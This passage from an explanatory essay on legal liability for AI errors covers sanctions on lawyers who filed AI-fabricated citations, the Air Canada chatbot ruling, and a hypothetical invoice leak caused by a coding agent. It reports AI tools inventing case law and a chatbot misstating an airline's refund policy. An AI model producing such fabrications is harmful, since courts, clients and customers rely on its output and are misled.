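The law creates no new right to compensation. An injured person still has to prove everything the claim requires, such as carelessness and a resulting loss. Defendants keep their other arguments. They can dispute what caused the harm, or argue that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault.

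It isn't clear how much it matters that defendants can no longer argue "the agent acted on its own", since courts had shown little sign of accepting that defence. It is harder to say where the ban ends, because defendants still seem to be allowed to argue that "no reasonable company could have foreseen that the agent would do this", and a good lawyer can turn the first argument into the second. No appeal court appears to have ruled on the difference yet.

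### Lawyers who sign false citations

When a court filing contains fabricated citations, courts hold the lawyer who signed it responsible. In US federal courts, a signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the document's legal claims. This certification lets the judge and the other side rely on the document without first asking who wrote it.

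In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting filing without checking the cases it cited. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), the court fined the lawyer who drafted the filing $3,000, and fined two others whose signatures were on it $1,000 each because they hadn't read it. In 2025, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which nearly all the quotations from earlier cases were fabricated.

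These fines are small compared with the cost of most lawsuits, and some judges no longer think they deter anyone. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from the case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar. One of the three led the practice group and had not used the AI himself. The judge did not punish the firm.

Courts have therefore sanctioned supervisors, but those supervisors' own names were on the filings. England's High Court went further in a 2025 ruling, saying that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to prevent such errors, and that in future cases it would ask whether they had.

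It is hard to say how common false citations in court filings have become. A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred decisions worldwide by the end of 2025. The current number is certainly higher, and the database can't include false citations that no judge noticed. Many of the people involved were representing themselves. Both they and the lawyers involved mostly used chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

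Government lawyers face the same rules. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the US Justice Department's ethics office released anonymous summaries of two cases in November 2026. In the first, a lawyer filed an AI-drafted document with invented quotations and then misled the court about it. The office found that the lawyer broke the rules "knowingly and intentionally". In the second, a lawyer uploaded documents to a public AI program despite a protective order, which the office called reckless.

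The office sent both cases to a unit that can recommend discipline by state bars. Bloomberg Law noted that the first summary matches its earlier reporting on a lawyer in North Carolina, who lost his job in March and later received a formal reprimand from a judge. What someone says after a mistake is discovered can matter as much as the mistake itself, as in *Mata*, where the lawyers at first stood by the invented cases.

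### Policy papers and statements to the public

Officials don't normally certify a policy paper to a court, so nobody can use these rules against Ruth for her invented article. People can challenge the decision that relied on it, as grant recipients did with the US health department's rules, but a successful challenge blocks the decision without fining the drafter. Any consequences for Ruth would come from her employer.

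An organisation may also have to pay if someone relies on what its AI tells them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount after booking. A page on the same site said he couldn't claim it after travelling, and the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another. The airline had to pay the customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

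The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a paying customer who had asked a specific question. Someone who reads a general claim in Ruth's paper has a much weaker case. The comparison would be closer if her ministry ran a chatbot that told residents which streets they could drive on, and a driver got a fine after following its advice.

### Who would pay for the invoice leak?

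Suppose strangers use Marta's button to download 1,000 invoices. Some of the customers are self-employed, so their invoices show names and home addresses. Marta's employer bought the coding agent from a software supplier, which runs it on another company's model. Joost approved the change.

In the EU, the Product Liability Directive wouldn't help the customers, because the fault leaked their data but didn't destroy it. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that the EU had planned a second law to make claims over AI easier, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The main remaining law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The employer normally has 72 hours to report the leak to the data protection authority, which can fine the employer. The customers can also claim compensation, even for distress.

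The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a company has to prove its security was adequate, and in 2024 that a company can't escape liability just by showing that someone under its authority made the mistake. The employer therefore can't simply blame Joost. No court seems to have decided whether the same applies when an AI agent makes the mistake, but it is hard to see why a company should get more leniency for choosing software than for hiring a person.

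GDPR applies only to data about people, so a company whose prices became visible to a competitor would have to bring a claim under its contract with Marta's employer.

In California, people can claim between $107 and $799 each without proving a loss if a larger company failed to keep their data reasonably secure. This covers names with Social Security or passport numbers, for example, but not names with only home addresses. If the invoices also showed the Social Security numbers of 1,000 self-employed customers, the total would be between $107,000 and $799,000. Without such data, the customers would have to rely on contract or negligence law and would usually have to prove an actual loss.

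| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Joost | Discipline at work; national employment law often limits what his employer can recover from him | Discipline or dismissal; his employer normally has to cover losses that arise from his job |
| His employer | A report to the authority, possible fines, and compensation for people and business customers | Contract and negligence claims, plus fixed damages for some data; can't say the agent acted autonomously |
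| The agent's supplier | Probably no GDPR claim, since it didn't hold the data; perhaps a contract claim from the employer | Possible negligence claims; can't use the barred defence but can say the employer should have checked |
| The model vendor | As for the supplier, but usually with no contract with the employer | As for the supplier, with a weaker link to the harm |

The employer is the most likely to pay in both places. It could try to recover money from the AI vendor, but vendors' terms usually make the customer responsible for checking the output.

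Seemann imagines a harsher outcome for the person in Joost's position, in which a judge can't send a language model to prison and so sentences whoever signed off the release. He mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which individual engineers took the blame. But those engineers had helped deceive regulators, whereas Joost overlooked a missing line. Criminal law usually requires intent or serious negligence, so an honest mistake in a review is unlikely to be enough unless it could have killed someone.

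Joost could still have to pay for carelessness. In Germany, for example, employees generally owe their employer nothing for slight negligence but may have to pay for much or all of the damage if they were grossly negligent. No court seems to have decided which of these applies to approving AI-written code unread. Joost's manager would have trouble calling it gross negligence after setting a quota that left him no time to read the code.

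The supplier's position is the least settled. If the agent's fault had deleted private photographs, the victims might argue that the code was a defective component manufactured by the supplier. The directive partly supports them, because it counts intangible items as components and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The supplier could reply that it made a tool, and that nobody holds the maker of a word processor responsible for a badly written contract. That comparison works well when a developer reads and accepts each change, but less well when the supplier also sells the feature that approves the code.
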